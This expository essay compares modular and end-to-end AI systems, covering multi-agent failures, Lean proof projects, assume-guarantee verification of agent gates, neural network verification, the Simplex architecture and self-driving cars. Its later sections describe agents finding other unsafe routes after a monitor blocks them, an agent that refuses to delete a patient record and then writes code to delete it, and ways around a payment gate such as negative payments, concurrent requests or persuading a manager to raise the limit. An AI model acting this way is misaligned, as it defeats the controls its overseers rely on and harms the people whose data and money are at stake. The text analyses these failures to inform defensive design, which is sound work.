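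Assembled systems bring practical gains familiar from other software, because engineers can replace one part, read the messages between parts, log every action and set permissions in code. Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Models*, give the example of an office assistant that starts workflows for a company whose approval rules keep changing. If the company trained the rules into the model, a new rule means retraining the model and retesting everything it does. If the rules are in the prompts, the edit is quick, but pieces of one rule may sit in several prompts and nobody knows what else the edit will alter. Schuler and colleagues propose keeping the rules in a separate file and having code check messages against it, so that a new rule requires retesting only at the boundary where the code checks messages. They report no experiment comparing this design with the alternatives.

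### The reply from joint training

The history Sutton described is evidence against dividing a job by hand. So is the BAR experiment, in which retraining on everything together narrowly beat separately trained experts. Services that exchange text are also limited to the information in that text, whereas a gradient can adjust every layer of a network at once.

Drexler expected developers to build broad abilities by combining focused ones. Many of today's scaffolds instead use one general model for every role, with a different prompt for each. This weakens his proposal less than it might seem to, because he also argued that a system can know a great deal about the world and have a narrow task. A general model with few permissions can still provide a bounded service.

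Training can also couple a model to its tools. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve how models use tools, and a model trained with one set learns that set's names, error messages and quirks. Engineers can still replace the tools, but the model may use the new ones less well until they retrain it.

### How much a scaffold adds as models improve

Scaffolds should become less valuable if better models can do what scaffolds once did for them. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, tested part of this idea by giving three models 65 real software bugs to fix with six sets of tools, which offered nearly the same abilities in different forms. One set had only a command line, and another added simple tools for searching, viewing and editing files. Each model attempted each bug ten times with each set, for 11,700 runs in all.

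The tools hardly changed the share of attempts that succeeded, but they did affect consistency. Xu and colleagues estimated how often nine attempts at the same bug would all succeed. This is a demanding test, because even with a 90% chance on each independent attempt, all nine succeed only 39% of the time. The simple tools raised the estimated rate from 2.0% to 9.4% for the weakest model, Qwen3Coder-30B. On this and two similar measures, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained only 1.7 to 3.1 percentage points and Kimi K2.5 about 1.4. Tools that gave the models a place to write down their thoughts had little effect.

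So the stronger models needed less help with routine steps, though three models are too few to establish a trend. The experiment also compared only ways of presenting the same abilities, whereas a scaffold can give a model something it lacks, such as a record of what dozens of other agents are doing.

Anthropic's project to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check shows how much such a record can matter. According to the project's paper, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after the team moved to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of what the agents have proved and what remains. This is one before-and-after comparison with no control, but it suggests that even very capable models needed outside structure to coordinate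 a large job.

The cost of such work has fallen steeply. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, compare their platform with an earlier project that formalized a textbook in a week. That project used 30,000 agents running Claude Opus 4.5 and produced 130,000 lines at an estimated cost of $100,000. On Prove2Me, six agents running newer models produced 151,000 lines from a different textbook in 13 days, using about $400 worth of consumer subscriptions. The two costs weren't calculated on the same basis, and both the models and the scaffold had changed. Chen and colleagues say that measuring how much each contributed would require an experiment with the model held fixed.

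### Links that the diagram leaves out

Suppose a coding product has four components. A planner splits a request into tasks, a coder writes the changes, a checker reviews them, and a tool layer runs commands and enforces permissions. The first three are prompts to a language model, and the tool layer is ordinary code. In the system's design diagram, the planner passes tasks to the coder, the coder passes code to the checker, and the coder and checker both use the tool layer.

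| As designed | Change planner | Change coder | Change checker | Change tool layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Affects planner** | X | | | |
| **Affects coder** | X | X | | X |
| **Affects checker** | | X | X | X |
| **Affects tool layer** | | | | X |

The diagram leaves out several links. Based on the links it includes, the connectivities are 2, 2, 1 and 3, and the team can improve the checker without affecting anything else.

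- **Model.** All three agents run on one model. If the team trains it further to write better code, the planner and checker change as well.
- **Wording.** The planner asks in plain English for someone to "tidy the login code", and the checker judges the result against the same phrase. A planner that words its tasks differently changes what the checker accepts.
- **Prompt.** The planner's prompt describes the tools, and an engineer has tuned it by trial and error to one version of the model. A renamed tool or a new model version may mean tuning it again.
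- **Memory.** The agents share a file of notes. If a new checker records past failures in more detail, the planner reads the notes and plans differently.

| With hidden links | Change planner | Change coder | Change checker | Change tool layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Affects planner** | X | model | memory | prompt |
| **Affects coder** | X | X | model | X |
| **Affects checker** | wording | X | X | X |
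| **Affects tool layer** | | | | X |

The connectivities are now 3, 3, 3 and 4, and *d** has risen from 3 to 4. A change to the checker can now affect the planner and the coder too. Such links are easy to miss in software that chains prompts together. Schuler and colleagues point out that this software separates the steps of a task but leaves the rules for how the steps interact in prompts and improvised checks.

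The tool layer's row still has only its own mark. A new model may make different requests, but it can't change which ones the code permits, as long as the agents can't edit that code. This makes the tool layer a good place for safety rules.

A shared model also weakens the checks that agents make on one another. Suppose the coder makes a mistake in 10% of its changes and a checker misses 10% of mistakes. If those misses are independent, 1% of changes contain an undetected mistake with one checker, and 0.01% with three. Now suppose that half the mistakes come from a misunderstanding built into the model, so that no checker running on the same model notices them. Then 5.5% of changes contain an undetected mistake with one checker, and still about 5% with three.

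Using a different company's model as the checker helps less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A program that runs the code and reports the result doesn't share the models' misunderstandings, although a test written by the model that wrote the code might.

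### How systems of several agents fail

The best-known study of these failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected run records from seven systems in which several language-model agents work together. Experts identified 14 kinds of failure by reading about 150 of the records closely, and a language model then labelled a larger set. *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks* (Flandre, Nwala and Giabbanelli, 2026) gives the share of each kind in the full set of 1,642 records.

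| Kind of failure | Share | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Wrong or ambiguous prompts, roles or workflows |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Agents ignoring or withholding information, or drifting from the task |
| Verification | 23.5% | Missing, incomplete or incorrect checks |

The second category is the closest to coupling, but ambiguous roles and weak checks can also let one agent's change harm another's work. The figures are shares of the failures found, so they don't measure how often the systems failed. We also can't conclude from them that dividing the work caused the failures, because a single agent can also misread a prompt or skip a check. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have a different mix of failures.

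Engineers could catch some design faults before a system runs, including conflicts between rules that each look reasonable alone. Flandre and colleagues describe a moderation system in which banned users have the right to appeal. If they must appeal by writing on a page, and the ban stops them from writing on any page, they cannot appeal.

Researchers wrote a program that checks a planned workflow against 12 rules about how its parts may connect. It reliably found the faults in 48 flawed workflows, and in 168 variants that rearranged the workflows without changing their logic. The researchers had planted the faults, so the test doesn't show how many real faults the rules would catch. They also reviewed ten commercial and open platforms for building agents. No platform checked all three of message formats, agent behaviour and coordination before a run, and four checked none of them.

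Failures have proved difficult to trace even when components exchange readable messages. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, and people marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure. The best automated method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time. An early mistake may look reasonable until much later, and several agents may repeat it in the meantime. The language models in that experiment are now old, and newer ones probably do better.

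Tracing a failure is easier when an exact test exists. In the long coding runs that Lyu and colleagues studied, a test that passed before an edit but failed afterward pointed to that edit as the source of the failure. Without such a test, someone has to read the whole conversation and judge which message contains the first error.

### Proofs as the favourable case

In mathematics, every part of a project can be tested. Lean is a programming language for writing statements and proofs so precisely that a program can check each step. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents used it to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities,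 but wrote none of the mathematics.

Lean alone doesn't make the work easy to divide. In an ordinary project, a change to one file forces Lean to recheck every file that depends on it, even if only a proof has changed and the statement is the same. Large groups of agents then have to queue to add their work.

Prove2Me avoids this by storing each statement separately from its proof. Suppose theorem A follows from lemmas B and C. One agent can prove A on the assumption that B and C are true, while two others work on B and C. The platform checks the proof of A against the exact statements of B and C, and marks A as proved once both have proofs. An agent can replace the proof of B with a completely different one without changing anything else. In a design structure matrix, a proof's column would have a single mark, while a statement's column would have one for every proof that uses it, so Chen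 and colleagues don't let anyone edit a statement after publication.

When a published statement turns out to be false, the agents have to replace it and rebuild whatever relied on it. In one project on Prove2Me, an agent based its plan on a lemma that a second agent then disproved. The first agent published a corrected version with the missing condition, which completed that branch of the proof. The interface is also precise enough for different companies' models to work together. Agents running Anthropic and OpenAI models completed another project jointly.

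*AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes a project at Tsinghua University that ran independent tasks in parallel but made changes one at a time when they could affect the whole project. This was 4.2 times as fast as working without parallel tasks. The statements to be proved had about six dependencies each, and the longest chain of dependencies was 458 levels deep. If agents had to finish each level before starting the next, this chain would limit how much extra agents could help. Publishing the statements first removes much of the wait, because an agent can assume the statements at a lower level before anyone has proved them.

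The largest such project covers the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. The company Axiom Math reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that its staff directed dozens of agents, which formalized the proof in 24 days and 43.1 million lines. The result contains 2.05 million separate declarations, according to *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues.

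*AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese news article, describes how the staff divided the work into 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. An agent that needed an unproved result could hand it to another agent. The agents wrote code so quickly that rechecking dependencies became a bottleneck, and engineers had to build a new system for storing results.

The agents also found a counterexample to a step in a 1986 proof of an important theorem. Using a later proof would have added many new dependencies. After Axiom consulted two of the mathematicians behind the original classification, the agents proved a new result that led to the theorem in the form the classification needed. Because the theorem still held in that form, the team could repair its proof without rebuilding the arguments that relied on it.

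### What the separation cost

The Fermat agents worked in isolation, which led them to repeat one another's work. In an assessment written afterwards and published by Anthropic, Claude estimated that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files duplicate material elsewhere in the project. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The proof is hard for people to read, and its versions of famous theorems cover only the special cases that it needs.

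Every file also depends on Lean itself and on Mathlib, its main mathematics library. When the project moved to newer versions of both, 26% of the proof files changed and 19% needed individual repair. As in BAR, the shared base was the hard part to replace.

A fault in the shared checker could be worse, since it might affect every proof. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published such a bug in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which shows Lean 4.33.1 marking a bogus proof, short enough to fit in a screenshot, as correct. Anthropic had also run its own proof through nanoda, a checker that other programmers wrote independently in a different language, which accepted every declaration. A false proof would pass both checkers only if each had a fault that let it through.

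Lean also doesn't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of the formal statements that a system had proved were faithful to the originals. Their solution is to have people check the final goal, its definitions and the main milestones, and leave the thousands of smaller lemmas to the agents. A badly chosen lemma can waste the agents' work, but it can't make a false goal provable.

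The Fermat agents shared a model, but they still reviewed one another's statements of the smaller lemmas and caught several false ones early. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about in words. Agents that share a model can therefore catch some of one another's mistakes, particularly when one of them does the calculation.

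### Safety rules that code can check

Some safety properties have parts that a program can check as strictly as Lean checks a proof.

| Property | Exact rule | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stays within its authority | Block any change outside a listed folder | Harmful changes inside the folder |
| Protects confidential data | Block outside messages after the agent opens a confidential file | Secrets in files that nobody labelled |
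| Reports failures truthfully | Attach the test program's own output to every report | Claims that no test covers |
| Refuses dangerous requests | None known | |

The first two rules cover actions that pass through the tool layer, where code can block them without relying on the model. The third works because a program can check whether the tests passed. Whether an answer would help someone build a weapon depends on its meaning and on what the reader already knows, and nobody has defined exactly which answers would. Developers use trained classifiers for such judgements, but the classifiers also make mistakes.

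As in mathematics, an exact rule can still state the wrong thing, and a safety rule has less room for error. When an agent tries a bad step in a proof, Lean rejects it and the agent tries again, which wastes only time and computing power. An agent that deletes a database or sends a payment may do harm before anyone checks the final result. The tool layer therefore has to check each action before carrying it out, or check the whole plan in advance. Flandre and colleagues describe a 2026 proposal by Meijer for checking plans, in which the agent first writes out its intended tool calls in a structured form. A program then looks for unsafe paths, such as one that carries confidential data from a search tool to an outgoing message, and the agent can act only if the plan passes.

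## Verifying a whole system from its parts

Blocking an agent's unsafe actions one at a time doesn't settle what an engineer can prove about the whole system. Suppose a system has five parts, each of which can be in ten states. If the parts don't affect one another, she can check them separately, which takes 50 checks. If each part's behaviour can depend on the states of all the others, she has to check all 10⁵ (100,000) combinations.

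| Parts that affect one another | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10 = 50 |
| Two | 10² + 3 × 10 = 130 |
| Three | 10³ + 2 × 10 = 1,020 |
| Four | 10⁴ + 10 = 10,010 |
| All five | 10⁵ = 100,000 |

The largest coupled group accounts for nearly all the work. Separating one part from a group of five removes about 90% of the checks.

### Assumptions and guarantees

The parts of a useful system affect one another, but engineers can still check them separately if they state exactly what each part requires from the rest. This method is called assume-guarantee reasoning. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) gives the simplest rule, for two parts *M*₁ and *M*₂.

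1. *M*₁ meets a guarantee *G* whenever an assumption *A* holds: *M*₁ ⊨ *A* → *G*
2. *M*₂ always makes *A* hold: *M*₂ ⊨ *A*
3. Therefore the two parts running together meet the guarantee: *M*₁ ∥ *M*₂ ⊨ *G*

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies" and ∥ means "running together with". If engineers replace *M*₂, they only have to check that the new version still satisfies *A*.

For example, a company wants an AI agent to pay its invoices but never to spend more than $1,000 a day. The agent sends each request to a gate, an ordinary program that keeps a running total *T* of the day's payments. The gate approves a payment of *x* dollars only if *x* is positive and *T* + *x* is at most 1,000, and then adds *x* to *T*. Since *T* starts at zero and no approval can take it above 1,000, it never exceeds the limit, whatever the agent requests. (Without the rule that *x* must be positive, the agent could request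 a payment of −$500 to lower the total.)

This proof is about *T*, but the company cares about its bank account. The two match only if every payment goes through the gate and nothing else can change *T*. This is the assumption *A*, which the rest of the system has to make true. For example, the bank might accept only payments signed with a secret key, with the sole copy on a machine the agent can't reach. Then no more than $1,000 can leave the account in a day. The proof doesn't involve the agent's neural network, so the company can retrain or replace the model without redoing the proof.

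The assumption is easy to get slightly wrong. If the gate handles two $300 requests at once, it may read *T* as 600 both times and approve both, bringing the company's spending to $1,200. The proof depends on the gate handling one request at a time, but this condition was never stated.

AI is making it less work to prove things about programs like this gate. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), much of the work is writing detailed proofs and finding invariants, which are statements that stay true throughout a program's run, such as *T* ≤ 1,000. Language models can now generate both, and a separate checker rejects the wrong ones, as Lean does in mathematics. This makes it practical for developers to prove things about more of the ordinary code in a scaffold.

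### When the assumptions fail

Păsăreanu and colleagues describe finding suitable assumptions as "typically a difficult manual process". Engineers can overlook an assumption that seems too obvious to write down. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) describe an agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank. In a trial run, it missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a rule for converting names had dropped the accents from Vietnamese letters. An agent can compare names correctly and still miss a match if another component changes their spelling.

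Assumptions can also be circular. Suppose a planner sends safe tasks as long as the checker's reports are accurate, and the checker's reports are accurate as long as the tasks are safe. These two facts don't prove that either part works correctly, since both could fail together. Engineers also have to show that both parts start out correct, and that each stays correct for one more step if the other has been correct so far.

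Learned components cause a deeper problem because their correct behavior can be hard to define. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light turns red. The contract for the brakes is clear. They must stop the car in time if the perception network outputs "red". The network, in turn, must output "red" whenever the light is red, but nobody can define a red light in terms of pixels, and tiny changes to an image can change the network's output.

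Their partial solution is to prove that a network's answer stays the same within small regions around known examples. For a network that advises drones on how to avoid collisions, they verified 177 such regions. In 52 of them, the proof ruled out only particular wrong answers. The guarantee does not apply outside the verified regions, so the system needs a monitor that recognises unfamiliar inputs and takes a safe action instead.

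### What can be proved about one network

The property researchers study most is local robustness, which means that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a small distance of a known one. Testing inputs one at a time can't prove this, because a proof has to cover infinitely many inputs.

The method that needs the least computation passes ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) shows why the resulting bounds are loose. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let two neurons compute *y*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *y*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂. Each *y* lies between −2 and 2. So does *y*₁ + *y*₂, because the *x*₂ terms cancel and leave 2*x*₁. A method that treats *y*₁ and *y*₂ as independent misses this cancellation and concludes that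 their sum lies between −4 and 4.

A verifier that ignores the links between neurons is fast but overestimates the range of outputs the network can produce, and the error grows with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found this when they split the calculation between two processors and used the fast method inside the divided blocks. With one divided block, the results matched an undivided calculation almost exactly. With three, the bounds were still valid but more than 700 units too wide. Another method, which stored the weights in pieces but reassembled each layer before using it, gave results identical to the undivided calculation. The coupling made it hard to analyze the pieces separately, but the weights could still be stored that way.

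An exact answer takes much more computation. In most of these networks, each neuron is either on or off for a given input, so a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, on-off patterns. Good verifiers rule out huge numbers of patterns at once, but the problem is NP-complete, and in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual competition that shows what current tools can attempt. Its problems include the following.

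| Network | Parameters | Property to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Large image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after tiny changes to any pixels |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class for reworded sentences |
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | Ten rules about which turn to advise |

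The best tool settled 2,575 problems in the main part of the competition, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. But the 138-million-parameter network has a simpler design than a language model. The vision transformers are more like language models, but they had only two or three layers and labelled about 60% of ordinary images correctly. A language model with seven billion parameters is roughly 90,000 times as large as those transformers. The sentence classifiers work on numbers that a separate language model produces, and the proofs don't cover that model.

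Kaulen and colleagues also found that some counterexamples worked on one computer but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. Whether a proof about a network holds may therefore depend on the hardware that runs the network.

Assume-guarantee reasoning can help with networks too. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* splits the verification of one network into smaller problems that need less memory, and calculates the assumptions between them automatically. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) verifies a network separately from the machine it controls. Engineers work out what the network must do for the whole system to be safe, use a network verifier to prove that it does, and prove the rest with a proof assistant. This method suits controllers that have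 few inputs and whose required behaviour an engineer can write as an equation.

### Language models

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, write that existing formal methods are "not readily applicable" to language models. They ask a narrower question: how likely is a model to give a harmful answer to one fixed prompt? If *n* sampled answers are all harmless, a standard formula puts the probability of harm below

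1 − (*α*/2)^(1/*n*)

with confidence 1 − *α*. At 99% confidence, 1,000 harmless answers put it below 0.53%. Getting the limit down to one in a million takes about 5.3 million harmless answers, for that prompt alone, and someone or something has to judge each one correctly.

Nazeri and colleagues' main contribution is a lower limit on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer. Their program searches for harmful answers and adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to them. The true probability can't be smaller than this sum, so the method can prove that a model is at least that dangerous, but not that it is safe.

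Testing also cannot easily establish that a model has learned exactly the intended rule. Testers would have to rule out every other rule the same design could have learned that matches the intended one on the examples tried so far. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) proves that adding a single attention head to a transformer design can raise the number of examples needed from manageable to exponential.

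Understanding a network's internals might offer a way around this, but progress has been modest. At the scale of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a verified circuit only for closing quotation marks. The researchers constructed that circuit themselves, so the proof doesn't apply to the mechanism the original model learned.

### Safe parts that are harmful together

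Some properties of a system can't be verified by checking each interface separately. Suppose a planning agent tells a testing agent to skip the slow tests. The testing agent reports that every test it ran passed, and a third agent tells the customer that the software passes its tests. Both reports are true given what their senders knew, so an engineer who checks each message for dishonesty won't find any, but the customer now believes something false.

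Combining agents can also create new abilities. If one agent can read confidential files but can't send messages, and another can send messages but can't read the files, neither can leak anything alone, but together they can. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves that checking agents individually can't rule this out, and acknowledges that security researchers have known of such cases for decades. In 900 recorded runs of agents using several tools, 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more earlier results together, though most of these dependencies are harmless. Spera's employer has a provisional patent on the methods.

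*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) also proves that approving only individually safe agents doesn't solve the problem. For example, suppose agents A1 and A2 hold different encrypted recipes for a poison, and B1 and B2 hold the respective keys. Pairing A1 with B2 or A2 with B1 is harmless. But anyone who wants to allow both pairs has to approve all four agents, which also allows A1 to meet B1 and decrypt a recipe. A monitor that could read everything the agents know might notice the danger, but the agents may belong to different companies.

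*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) examined how often skills, the add-on abilities that users install in agents, become dangerous in combination. A scanner checked 211,575 pairs of skills that had each passed the safety policy alone, and flagged 22% of the pairs for combinations such as reading files and sending data out. Human auditors reviewed 200 of the flags and judged only about 18% valid, after weighting for how common each pattern was. These figures suggest that roughly 4% of the pairs carry a real risk, though not all of those would lead to harm in use.

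Spera's method lets engineers check a combination without testing every pair. They list everything the installed parts can do, add whatever those abilities jointly make possible, and repeat until the list stops growing. If no forbidden ability appears, the combination is safe. A computer can do this quickly, but the answer is only as reliable as the rules about which abilities enable which others.

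Building a system as one large model would not avoid these interactions. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that treating such a model as a single component merely groups many inputs, parts and human decisions together. Accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification.

### What has been verified for agents

Tuan and Sanyal point out that proofs about single networks don't cover the rules a business cares about, such as never approving a loan above a borrower's debt limit. Traditional methods for checking software also require a precise description of how the system moves from one state to the next, and a language model has none. Most proofs about agents therefore concern the workflow around the model. For example, the structural rules that Flandre and colleagues tested cover how components connect, not what a model will write.

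*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that the main bottleneck was writing the specification. On one benchmark, when language models translated plain-English planning tasks into a formal language, only 25% to 34% of the translations kept the original meaning. Lean projects have the same problem with their formal statements.

Many methods that check an agent's plan before it acts require a fixed workflow, so they can't be used with agents that decide each step as they go. Monitors that check each action as it happens are more mature. One reduced a household agent's unsafe actions by 65%. In a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, they often found another unsafe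 route. This result rests on a single study, and Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the review's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating.

### Letting a simple controller overrule a complex one

The Simplex architecture is a well-tried way for aerospace engineers to use a component they can't verify. The unverified component, a complex controller, normally runs the machine. A monitor watches the machine's state and hands control to a simple backup when danger is near. Engineers have to verify only the monitor and the backup. *GURU* (2026) traces the design to a 2001 paper by Sha and follows its later use in flight control and spacecraft. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the same three parts for systems that use deep learning.

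The monitor must switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent a failure. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with a backup that brakes at 5 metres per second squared, needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the road every half second, and the complex controller might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared between checks, the car could travel another 10 metres and reach 21 metres per second, at which speed it needs about 44 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch when an obstacle is about 54 metres away. On ice, where the backup might brake at only 1 metre per second squared, that distance rises to about 231 metres, so a proof that assumes dry roads no longer holds.

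The backup should also work differently from the main controller, since a copy of a learned component would share its faults, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the Simplex design partly because complete verification of realistic learned systems is still infeasible. *GURU* adapts the design to language-model agents. The agents propose actions, a rules engine checks them, and a conventional, validated program takes over when a proposal breaks the rules. This works best where such a program exists, for instance to calculate an orbit. For an office agent, the usual backup is to stop, which is not always safe. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

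### Actions and aims

A verified gate or backup limits what an agent does without revealing what it is trying to do, which is partly an advantage for safety. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, asked agents to delete a patient's record "just for fun". In one run the agent refused, calling the request unethical and illegal, then repeatedly opened the patient file and wrote code to remove the record. A gate that blocks changes to patient records would have prevented the deletion regardless of what the agent had said. The models were old by 2026 standards and the experiment had only four tasks, but the difference between what an agent says and what it does doesn't depend on how common such failures are.

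Yu and colleagues also designed a monitor that compares an agent's actions with its stated intentions, and it caught the violations in recorded runs. But a recording can't show what an agent would have tried next, and the transaction study suggests it might have found another way.

A guarantee about actions covers only the channels and limits that engineers thought of. The payment agent could send the full $1,000 to a fraudster every day, or persuade a manager to raise the limit, without violating the guarantee. Ruling that out by proof would require a precise definition of good aims for the agent and a way to check billions of weights against it, and neither exists.

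### Modular and end-to-end driving

Self-driving cars allow a practical comparison because companies have built both modular and end-to-end systems. In a modular design, separate stages detect objects, predict how they will move and plan a path. In an end-to-end design, one network learns to drive from camera images. Tesla adopted the end-to-end design for city streets in version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. According to the release notes, a single network replaced more than 300,000 lines of code. Waymo long kept its stages more distinct, although they also rely on learned networks.

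Modular designs can make faults easier to trace. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other while a tow truck was pulling it backwards at an angle. Waymo traced both crashes to the prediction stage, which had incorrectly predicted the pickup's path because of the way it was facing. The company started sending out a fix nine days after the crashes. Tesla's older software allowed similar repairs. In 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars that could roll slowly through stop signs and fixed them by switching off the feature responsible.

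An end-to-end network has no such feature to switch off, so engineers have to retrain it or add a rule outside it. In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that their driving software had run red lights and entered the wrong lanes. The investigation doesn't prove that the end-to-end design was at fault. Separate stages don't guarantee a quick repair either. In late 2025 the Austin school district reported that Waymo cars were still illegally passing stopped school buses after a software update meant to prevent it, and Waymo issued a recall that December.

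Which design improves faster depends on how you measure improvement. Tesla's software soon worked on most kinds of American road, but with a driver supervising. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020 and then expanded city by city. Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the car.

Waymo has published stronger evidence of safety than Tesla has. Kusano and colleagues (2025, *Traffic Injury Prevention*), who included Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million miles driven without a human at the wheel with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or death. Tesla's figures mostly describe cars with a supervising driver, so they measure the person and the software together.

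This evidence comes from counting crashes of the whole car, not from combining proofs about its modules. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) still lists limited use of formal verification and runtime monitoring as a gap in autonomous vehicles. Waymo and Tesla also differ in much more than modularity. Waymo's cars carry laser sensors and radar, use detailed maps and operate in chosen areas, whereas Tesla relies mainly on cameras and lets customers use its driving system almost anywhere. Any of these differences could explain Waymo's safety record.

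The two designs have also been converging. In *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023), Hu and colleagues kept separate modules for perception, prediction and planning but trained them together to improve the final plan. In December 2025, Waymo described a similar system, whose components are trained together and pass learned signals to one another but also produce explicit descriptions of objects and roads. A separate layer checks each planned path before the car follows it.
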